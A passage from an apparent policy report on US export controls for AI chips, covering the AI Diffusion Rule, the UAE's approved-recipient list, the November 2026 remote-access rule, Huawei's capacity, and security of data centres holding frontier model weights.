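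Revocable permission also has a direct financial cost. Developers borrow heavily to build data centres and count on rent from customers to repay the loans. If a licence arrives late, the payments fall due while the racks are empty. Harithas expected many local owners to respond by leasing their buildings to American cloud companies, which could get chips more easily, instead of running the data centres themselves.

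The Trump administration accepted part of this argument. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it objected that the tiers would have reduced dozens of countries to second-class status. The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models from foreign users in June 2026 strengthens the recipients' case, because allied governments lost access through no fault of their own.

The evidence that recipients would form a bloc is weaker. Harithas wrote as an analyst at a Washington think tank, and governments that want licences have reason to keep their complaints private. The Middle East Institute has outlined a shared AI system for the six Gulf monarchies, with joint planning of computing, energy and regulation. In July 2026 Just Security cited two Gulf investments in France as signs of interest in options outside the American and Chinese systems. The Emirati investment is in the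 Paris data centre that Mistral will use, and the Saudi one is in the quantum-computing firm Pasqal. But Mistral trains on Nvidia chips, so the Emirati investment may support an alternative to American models without replacing American hardware.

So far, the UAE has sought a higher status, the first step Harithas expected countries to take, and it got one in July 2026. BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody has seen how a country would respond to several years of them.

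### Whether China can supply the chips instead

Epoch AI compares Huawei's production with Nvidia's. The speeds and memory bandwidths in the table come from published specifications, and the other figures are estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute produced in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
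| Peak speed of a leading chip at 4 bits, in trillions of operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 4 (Ascend 950DT) | 8 (B300) |
| Price per chip | About $20,000 | About $40,000 |

By this estimate, Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, with an upper bound of about 6 per cent. The measure includes Nvidia's very high speed at 4 bits, so the gap in 16-bit training is probably somewhat smaller. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers get less of the chips' theoretical speed.

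Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's model assumes that it will use up the stock in 2026. If Huawei then uses only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

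Chinese customers also compete for these chips. In September 2026 Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, told foreign journalists that the company couldn't meet demand in China and had no plans for a full international expansion. It was supplying several countries in "quite limited" volume, according to Huawei's summary (2026). Companies seldom tell potential buyers that they can't deliver, so this is fairly good evidence of a shortage, although Huawei may also have wanted to avoid drawing American attention to its foreign customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

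Huawei's foreign AI chip sales on record are mostly offers and plans. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a deployment of 3,000 Huawei chips, the first outside China, but her office retracted the remarks a day later. That July, Huawei offered small batches of its older Ascend 910B to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* (2025). The company has also considered Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026), and by September 2026 it was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. BIS has discouraged buyers by warning that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world may break American export rules.

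Huawei could not have replaced the large American orders. G42's first 35,000 processors equal about a tenth of Huawei's output for 2026. To match them, Huawei would have to supply about 176,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than half of the year's production. The 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the UAE's preliminary agreement would provide more compute than everything Huawei makes (all comparisons calculated).

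Huawei could fill a smaller order. If Beijing sent a twentieth of the company's 2026 output abroad for diplomatic reasons, that would be 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several modest national data centres. They could run Chinese open-weight models well. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so a dozen 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each could hold one copy, and 3,000 could hold 250. At the prices in the table, Huawei and Nvidia also offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters a good deal for running models. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent. If Epoch AI's estimate doesn't already include that increase, Nvidia is well ahead on this measure too.

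Huawei can also serve foreign customers without selling them chips. On 30 November 2026, its cloud division opened an Ascend 950 computing service to customers outside China (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). The same shortage limits this service, because every foreign customer uses capacity that Chinese developers want.

If the United States refuses to sell chips for a large training cluster in 2026, China will not supply them instead, and this will probably remain true through 2028. China could plausibly supply a few thousand chips for running existing models. An official who argues that China would replace refused U.S. exports should specify which order Huawei could fill and by when. The answer may change as Chinese memory production grows, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from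 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

### Whether exports take chips or power from American developers

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could find, so a chip sold to a Gulf company was one an American company couldn't have. Their conclusion follows if supply is fixed, which is roughly true over a year because factories take longer than that to build. Over several years, foreign orders may also encourage manufacturers to expand.

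How far an export reduces the supply of chips to American companies depends on the size of the order. The first licences for G42 and Humain together cover 70,000 processors, about 1.2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. The UAE's 500,000 a year would be about 8.5 per cent, but 400,000 of those would go to American companies, which could use them for their own models and customers. American companies would therefore lose access to only 100,000, or 1.7 per cent (percentages calculated from Epoch AI's estimate). At $40,000 per processor, each of the two licences is worth about $1.4 billion, while America's largest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The displacement is small at the level of the 2025 licences, but it would become serious if several countries received hundreds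 of thousands of chips for their own companies.

One argument for exporting chips is that a data centre in Abu Dhabi uses none of the electricity that American developers need. Some supporters of the Gulf deals believe that the United States can't supply enough. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider that worry overblown. They blame much of the shortage on slow permits, which American regulators can fix, and note that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway also have abundant energy. Just Security adds that companies able to build in the Gulf will lobby less for permit reform at home, and suggests tying later batches of Gulf chips to equal progress on American construction.

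### Whether building abroad is faster or cheaper

Before the war with Iran, the UAE could connect large data centres slightly faster than the United States. In July 2026 Just Security described a model, published by two of the article's authors, in which connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research organisation GovAI, compared the total cost of building and running a site of that size and found the two countries about equal. GovAI called its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. The 22-month average therefore probably relies on a few recent sites or on adjusted figures for smaller ones.

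The Just Security model then adds the effects of the war, using assumptions it describes as relatively conservative. It assumes that construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise by 10 per cent, and war insurance costs 0.5 per cent of the capital investment each year. With these changes, the return on a data centre in the UAE is likely to fall below the return on one in the United States. A six-month delay alone would turn the UAE's two-month lead into a four-month lag. The delay would be especially expensive for an operator that had already bought its chips, because AI chips last only three to five years and would lose 10 to 17 per cent of their useful lives in storage.

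Iranian strikes on data centres in the region have already interrupted service. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in July. Satellite images indicated that work on Stargate UAE continued, though the war had almost certainly slowed it.

These models describe 100-megawatt sites. The Gulf's advantage could be greater for a campus of a gigawatt or more, where an American developer may wait years for a grid connection. GovAI's model leaves out differences in that waiting time. An applicant who says a large Gulf site will be ready sooner should show a dated power contract and compare the site with a real alternative in the United States or an allied country. Without such evidence, speed and cost are weak reasons to approve a shipment.

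### Who holds the leverage after delivery

Before delivery, the United States can withhold chips that the buyer can't get elsewhere. After delivery, it can still refuse new licences, but the host can freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. Just Security wrote in 2025 that it was too early to tell whether the terms of the Gulf deals were balanced enough to last.

The United States' main threat is to stop future shipments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call it the strongest tool for enforcing a deal, because the buyer needs replacement chips every three to five years. At that rate, a site that replaces its chips evenly would lose a fifth to a third of them in the first year after a cut-off. That loss would be serious for a company planning a long-term business, but would come too late to prevent a one-time misuse. A host that took over a cluster could finish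 a 90-day training run before many of the chips wore out.

A supplier can withdraw access to a closed model much faster, as happened in June 2026. But each withdrawal shows other countries that American services are unreliable, which makes Harithas's prediction more likely to come true. Withdrawing access also has no effect on a host that runs open-weight models.

Defenders of wide export argue that America's position strengthens over time, because a country that has built its software and trained its engineers around Nvidia would find it hard to switch. This dependence does grow after delivery, but it gives Washington much more influence over what a country buys next than over what people do with the chips already there. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that compute relies on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. An oil-style embargo is hard to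 impose because there is no single point of control.

Ownership also affects how easily a host government could take control of the data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer to divide large exports among competing companies, because a government would find it difficult to nationalise and combine their data centres. Just Security was particularly concerned about an arrangement in which G42 would own the whole Abu Dhabi campus and rent space to American firms. Under that arrangement, a host that wanted control would have to take over only one domestic company instead of several foreign ones.

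The UAE's promotion in July 2026 removed much of the usual pressure. G42's new purchases need no individual licences and don't carry the security conditions the Commerce Department attached to its earlier purchases. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company, but the UAE made no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* that the administration gave away all its leverage.

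BIS can still change the rule, and the November 2026 limits on serving restricted companies also apply in the UAE. But reversing a public promotion would be a major diplomatic step, whereas officials could once quietly delay a single licence. The United States is therefore less likely to respond to a moderate violation, and the UAE knows this.

### From findings to a decision

The hypothetical operator in Johor from the previous section wants 20,000 GB300 processors. That order equals about 50,000 H100-equivalents and 0.3 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, and Huawei would need about 100,000 of its 950DTs to match it (all three figures are calculated). The order is well below the level at which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy start to worry about frontier training. Huawei is unlikely to be able to replace all of it, so the operator has a strong reason to accept conditions.

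Leakage is the main objection to approval. In the middle case, about 6,200 of the chips end up serving restricted companies, mostly through rental. An enforceable limit of 1 per cent on rental to such companies would reduce the expected total to about 1,800. Delivering the chips in four batches would limit losses further. If the operator diverted 40 per cent of the first 5,000 and inspectors noticed before the next delivery, the loss would be 2,000 chips instead of 8,000. A smuggler could wait until the last batch, so the checks have to continue after it. Officials have a good case for approval if they can get these terms, and should refuse if they can't.

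Some rows in the table below matter more than others. Heavy leakage, or a frontier-scale cluster under a foreign state's control, should normally outweigh a commercial gain, because the exporter can't recover what it has lost. Small differences in cost or speed should rarely decide a case.

| Question | Towards approval | Towards refusal | Towards conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the order? | Tens of thousands of chips over two to three years | More than a million H100-equivalents for one state-backed company | Close to 400,000 H100-equivalents, or a smaller order that is likely to grow |
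| Who will control the chips? | Several competing firms, or an experienced American operator | One state-backed company that keeps its ties to China | A local company that accepts inspections and reporting |
| How much is likely to leak? | A few per cent | A large share, with no way to limit customers | A large share, mostly through rental that the operator can restrict |
| Could Huawei fill the order? | Yes, within months and at similar quality | No, so refusal would keep the capability from the buyer | No, so the buyer has reason to accept strict terms |
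| Are American developers short of the same chips? | No, or they would use most of the site | Yes, and the host's companies would keep most of the chips | Yes, but the contract reserves a share for them |
| Is the site faster or cheaper? | Yes, by a wide margin after war risk and grid delays | No, and an allied country could host the same work | Only if the buyer meets dated targets for power and construction |
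| What leverage remains after delivery? | The buyer will need regular replacements and American support | The whole order arrives at once and later purchases need no licence | The exporter can stop later batches after a violation |
| How would the recipient respond to refusal? | It has a credible offer from another supplier | It would rent compute from a trusted provider | It would accept limits in return for stable rules and a route to better access |

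## Choosing the legal terms of an export

An official who approves a sale on conditions has to put those conditions into a legal form. For the operator in Johor, the conditions were a limit on restricted customers, delivery in four batches, and checks that continue after the last batch. American export policy has five instruments that could include such conditions.

| Instrument | What it controls | Where it fails |
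|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | One buyer, one quantity, one stated use | Officials judge each order separately and may miss the running total |
| Country cap | The total compute a country imports | It ignores who uses the chips, and it ages as chips improve |
| Approved end user | Who may receive chips | It sets no limit on quantity unless BIS adds one |
| Agreement between governments | The host state's own conduct | Exporters and operators are not parties to it |
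| End-use rule | What people do with the chips, even after the sale | It depends on operators knowing and reporting their customers |

The individual licence is the most precise of the five. The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 for case-by-case sales to China shows how much BIS can require. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent barred parties from getting remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list all remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS could write similar terms into a licence for Malaysia. But a licence is based on a description of the buyer's business at the time of application, and somebody has to keep checking that the description is still accurate.

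An agreement between governments can cover matters outside an exporter's control, such as the host country's customs inspections or its ties to China. But it changes nothing for an exporter until BIS issues a licence or rule to implement it. The United States and the UAE reached an agreement in May 2025. G42 got its first licence under it six months later, and BIS wrote wider access into its regulations fourteen months after the agreement.

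### Country caps and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. One reason for a worldwide scheme was that data centres were being built quickly in countries where chips could be sent without a licence. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion among outside analysts, the chip researcher Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel believed much of the Malaysian capacity was for Chinese companies. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, described a Chinese operator's data centre across the street from a large Nvidia cluster, with the same local partner for both.

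The rule sorted the world into three tiers. Companies from the top tier, 18 close partners including France, Japan and South Korea, could buy almost without limit but had to sign a certification about how they would use the chips. According to JD Supra, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment if the order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The bottom tier, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, could buy nothing. Every other country was in the middle tier and got a national allocation.

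That allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,800 TPP each, this equals the 50,000 H100s that most commentators quoted. A country that used all of it on H100s could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than seven times the estimate for GPT-4. With GB300 processors, it could have performed only about 1.0 × 10²⁶, because those chips have a high TPP relative to their speed at 16 bits (both figures are calculated).

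The cap had several exceptions. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on the national allocation. A country's allocation could be doubled if its government signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. The largest exceptions were for two kinds of approved companies.

A company headquartered in a middle-tier country could apply to become a "national validated end user". Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) points out that such a company could import more than six times as much computing power as its whole country could import without approval. Each company's limit would have been about 320,000 H100-equivalents per country by the end of 2027.

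A company from the United States or another top-tier country could become a "universal validated end user" and build in most of the world under one authorisation. In return it accepted limits on where it placed its chips:

- at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power had to stay in top-tier countries, counting the United States
- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one middle-tier country
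- an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

The caps fell mainly on local companies, and American competitors could largely avoid them. This was the recipients' most concrete objection. An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia without using any of the country's allocation of 50,000. Four such companies could have placed 280,000 there, while all unapproved Malaysian firms together shared the 50,000.

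Hughes Hubbard & Reed also expected a race among importers, because whoever ordered first would use up the quota. A hospital network that took a year to plan its purchase might have found nothing left. The tiers also split the European Union, putting Poland in the middle tier and Germany in the top one, although goods move freely between them. Fifty thousand chips in Johor use up the same allocation whether a Malaysian bank or a company from Shenzhen rents them, so BIS needed other rules to control who rents the chips.

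A cap's one advantage over the other instruments is that it limits accumulation, because someone has to keep a running total.

BIS never enforced the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the May 2025 announcement. The November 2026 rule deleted the text, along with the exception for small orders, the approval scheme for data centres and the control on model weights, which a later section covers (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

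### Approved end users and the United Arab Emirates

In the UAE, G42's individual licence of November 2025 came with security and reporting requirements. Eight months later, in July 2026, BIS put G42 on a list of recipients that need no licence.

Some commentary on the July rule gives the impression that anyone in the UAE can now import AI chips freely. The text in the Federal Register is narrower. An exporter escapes the licence requirement only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list, which has three parts:

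- **UAE government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies, contractors and grantees do not qualify.
- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud and services company.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The oil company ADNOC is state-owned but not a government agency, so it would still need a licence to import its own chips. It can presumably use OpenAI's models on G42's chips without a licence, because American export law defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, and a customer who rents computing time doesn't receive any goods. If that reading is right, the list restricts who can hold chips in the UAE much more than who can use them.

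MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor behind Mistral's Paris data centre, is not on the list either. BIS announced only that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company. Others can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

G42's place on the list is temporary. The introduction to the rule gives G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to become US companies, and if they fail, they must reapply to keep their approval. A note to the list is stricter, ending their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Either way, G42 has less than nine months of assured access. BIS has not stated what share of American ownership would be enough, which leaves much to negotiation.

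That deadline is one of the few remaining ways to apply pressure. The rule does not limit the number of chips, and officials no longer learn of each order in advance through a licence application. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year, including those for oil equipment, satellites and other goods as well as chips. BIS still keeps an export control officer in the country.

Officials choose the names on an approved list, and critics question their reasons in this case. In 2025 MGX, whose chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun, put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a vehicle backed by the sheikh had also agreed, four days before President Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. The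 White House replied that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. World Liberty denied that the president had any part in the deal.

The reporting establishes payments and dates, but not that anyone exchanged chips for money. The US has ordinary strategic reasons for favouring the UAE, and BIS gives several in the rule, including the UAE's role in the war with Iran. Outsiders can't test either explanation because BIS didn't publish its reasons for choosing each company. The suspicion of an exchange would carry less weight if BIS had set criteria for ownership, customers and security and shown how G42 met them.

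### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Accounts of the November rule give different dates because it came out in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 15 November 2026 and released the full text for public inspection on the 16th. The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which BIS confirms happened on 19 November. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies have to comply in the meantime.

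An exporter first has to check whether the rule covers its goods. The rule applies to advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts usually escape US export law, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that this exception is not available under the rule.

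The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. This applies wherever the data centre is. Only the compute that restricted companies can use counts towards the threshold, so a very large site with a few small Chinese customers may stay below it. WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted companies receive, in the plural, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. An operator with two Chinese tenants at 8 million TPP each would be unwise to rely on Katten's wording, because the tenants' combined 16 million TPP exceeds the threshold.

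Operators have to count linked data centres together, so a company can't stay below the threshold by renting 11 million TPP in each of five buildings and running them as one cluster.

**Indirect customers.** The rule covers compute supplied "to or for" a restricted company, including through an intermediary. It applies even to a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners if that firm rents chips to train a model for a client in Shanghai. Suppliers therefore have to ask about their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer doubts that existing contracts entitle them to that information.

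**Presumed knowledge.** In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. WilmerHale and Katten explain that an exporter is presumed to know of a violation if a data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information about its customers. The National Law Review calls this a red flag that the exporter must resolve before it ships. The two readings probably have the same effect in practice, because an exporter can answer the presumption with reliable information from another source, but cannot use ignorance as a defence if it didn't ask.

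After delivery, any switch to supplying restricted companies above the threshold needs a licence, and the seller must warn the buyer of this. BIS treats such a change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips don't move.

**Existing services.** A data centre that was already supplying restricted companies at this scale must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens those that continue without a licence with "future export restrictions", which could cut off their access to new chips. Nobody yet knows exactly which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. One obvious point of dispute is whether a contract signed before the rule qualifies for chips that arrive after it.

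Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Exports to about 40 other countries already required one, according to Legal 500. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. The exemption covers only the destination requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor that supplies more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer needs a licence just as a Malaysian company would.

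**Recommender systems.** The limit on restricted customers exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product for a user. A system qualifies only if it is designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption matters a good deal in Johor, where the dominant tenant is ByteDance, whose business relies on recommending videos. It will also be hard to police, since the same chips can both rank videos and train a language model.

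BIS can still inform a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence, even if these provisions don't cover it. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a chip ordered by an unapproved designer is below the controlled level. Otherwise a company that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a factory in Taiwan make them.

Lawyers disagree about what the rule changed for the UAE. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the country, with an exception for approved recipients, but BIS's own summary lists only the five countries above as new. The July notice explains the discrepancy. The regulations then still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS enforced only for some destinations, and BIS used it to control exports of the most advanced chips to the UAE. When BIS deleted that requirement in November,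 it needed another legal basis for the UAE, which no longer belonged to any country group that requires a licence. The requirement Holland & Knight describes is therefore best understood as the July arrangement with a new legal basis. G42 and the other listed recipients keep their access, and other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

### The Johor data centre under the rule

The hypothetical operator in Johor is Malaysian-owned and wants 20,000 GB300 processors. At about 60,000 TPP each, they total 1.2 billion TPP, a hundred times the threshold. Malaysia's new status means that the exporter needs a licence whatever the total, and whether the limit on restricted customers also applies depends on who rents the chips.

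Suppose a Malaysian bank takes 5,000 processors. It has no restricted parent and trains no models for others, so its processors don't count toward the threshold. The Singapore subsidiary of a games company in Shenzhen takes 120, or 7.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold on its own. A locally owned start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 and uses 100 of them to train a model for a carmaker in Shanghai. Because the carmaker is a restricted company, those 100 add 6 million TPP, bringing the total to 13.2 million. On WilmerHale's reading, the exporter must also get approval for this use.

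The operator might never have noticed. The games company's ownership is easy to look up, but the start-up's client appears only in the start-up's contracts. If the operator tells the exporter that its customers' business is confidential, the exporter has to get the information another way or stop the sale.

If an online retailer from Hangzhou contracts to use 400 processors to rank products for shoppers, their 24 million TPP are exempt as long as the arrangement is reported to BIS and the retailer uses them for nothing else. If it starts using the same processors to write product descriptions, it loses the exemption and exceeds the threshold by itself. Somebody then needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved and the contract may not have changed.

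The operator could reduce its paperwork by changing its owner or location, but the limit on restricted customers would apply to every version of the site in the table.

| The same data centre | Does the destination require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysian owner | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Johor, subsidiary of an American company | No, if the supplier reports monthly |
| Near Paris, French owner | No |
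| Abu Dhabi, G42 | No, until at least 6 April 2027 |
| Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company not on the list | Yes |
| Riyadh, Humain | Yes |

For the Malaysian owner, the terms recommended earlier fit best in an individual licence. The end-use rule already limits restricted customers to 1 per cent, so the licence would have to add delivery in batches, regular lists of customers, and a right of inspection. BIS should also require the lists to include indirect users, since the start-up's client in Shanghai is the one most likely to go unnoticed.

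Approved status would suit this operator badly, because the operator has no record for BIS to judge. It suits a company that has run many sites for years and would lose a lot of business if BIS removed it from the list. Even then, BIS would do well to limit the quantity of chips the approval covers, as it did for national companies under the AI Diffusion Rule but not for G42.

### Criticisms and South-East Asian responses

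The most serious legal objection is that BIS may be exceeding its authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing time is a service. WilmerHale points out that BIS had itself supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS can reply that it is still controlling chips, since a licence to receive them has always depended on their use. That argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for a data centre that imported its chips lawfully years ago and has only taken on a new tenant. WilmerHale adds that BIS never identified which existing prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

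A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 act excludes export rules from the usual forms of judicial review. A company could still argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, but few operators will want to sue the agency that decides whether they can get more chips.

Companies in the region also object to BIS's claim that some of this business was illegal all along. BIS says a licence was already required when a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half its compute, and it urges companies in that position to report themselves. The National Law Review ridicules this as a prohibition that nobody could see until now. Operators did have some notice of the risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military use, as Mondaq reported. But that warning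 was not a general ban, and the guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued on 31 May reassured bona fide operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing activities if they were otherwise following the regulations.

The threshold bothers smaller operators. It is less than half the amount that the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import each year as a small order, though that limit counted the chips a buyer received and this one counts the compute that restricted companies use. Someone who wants tighter controls could object that this rule is too lenient, because without a presumption of denial BIS could in principle license most of the Chinese demand that the rule is meant to restrict. Only the decisions on existing tenants in early 2027 will show how strict the rule is.

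Those decisions may also depend on which part of the government makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies don't normally announce that others wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. If BIS is reluctant, it could weaken the rule by granting licences generously.

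Governments in South-East Asia have so far responded with more caution than defiance. Malaysia had required a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips since July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, in the week before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Comparing the two would expose orders too large for a site's power supply. Singapore's government said it was studying the rule.

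These governments have a practical reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export law, and Malaysia and Singapore sell a great deal to the United States. But the exemption for American buyers gives them a grievance, similar to the complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian operator must wait for a licence, while an American competitor nearby can order at once. The Business Times has reported that the curbs are tilting Malaysia's industry towards American companies. That advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though no policy has followed yet.

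### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority by amending the 2018 act so that BIS could control remote use of listed technology much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but WilmerHale confirms that it had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Passage would strengthen the November rule for the future but would not by itself settle whether the older rentals were legal.

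Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after the president had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. The act would treat sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like arms sales, giving Congress 30 days to review a licence and a chance to block it. For third countries, the more important part is an exemption that would let trusted American companies send chips to their own data centres abroad without individual licences, provided they met security and ownership standards. This would restore by statute something close to the universal approval in the AI Diffusion Rule, without the rule's country caps.

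Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, its last well-documented step. The bill faces the same 3 January deadline. An exporter planning deliveries for 2027 should therefore work from the July and November rules and treat both bills as possible changes to them.

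## Securing a data centre that holds frontier models

An export licence can set security terms for the data centre where the chips will run. Those terms matter most if a developer puts a closed frontier model there, because anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. RAND, an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (RAND, 2024).

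At least one leading model has leaked. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an early version of one of its models was circulating online, and blamed an employee of an early-access customer. The leak therefore came from outside Mistral's premises, as would a leak from a data centre that a developer rents abroad.

### What has to be protected

**Weights in storage** are relatively easy to protect, because the developer can encrypt the file and keep the key elsewhere. Backups need the same protection, and so do the many checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) that a training run produces, since the later ones may be nearly as good as the final version.

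**Weights in use** are harder to protect than stored weights. A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so a running model always has a readable copy in memory.

**Training code and methods** can help a rival build its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across source code, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The study lists 44 ways to steal it.

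A thief with access to an administrator account can avoid breaking the encryption, because anyone who can install software on a server can usually read the data it is processing.

The chips and the building need protection from tampering as well as theft. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. A technician could install one in seconds, and an inventory of the chips would not reveal it.

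### How a foreign site changes the threat

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. Most of its analysis assumes that a foreign state is working secretly. It warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders.

The host state's intelligence service may be able to order a data centre employee to help it and forbid that person to tell the company, whereas a foreign spy in Virginia has to recruit an employee without the FBI noticing. The service can also send officers into the building openly, and the operator cannot call the police to stop them.

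The host country also controls the electricity. In March 2026, UAE authorities cut power to a cluster of Amazon data centres after a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. That was an ordinary safety measure, but a government could do the same in a dispute with an operator.

A host state could seize a data centre openly or copy a model secretly. Copying is more attractive to a government that wants to keep buying chips, because the exporting country would notice a seizure at once and could stop selling replacements, but might never notice a copy. Security terms for a friendly host should therefore focus on secret copying, although most of the measures also make a seizure less useful.

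### RAND's five security levels

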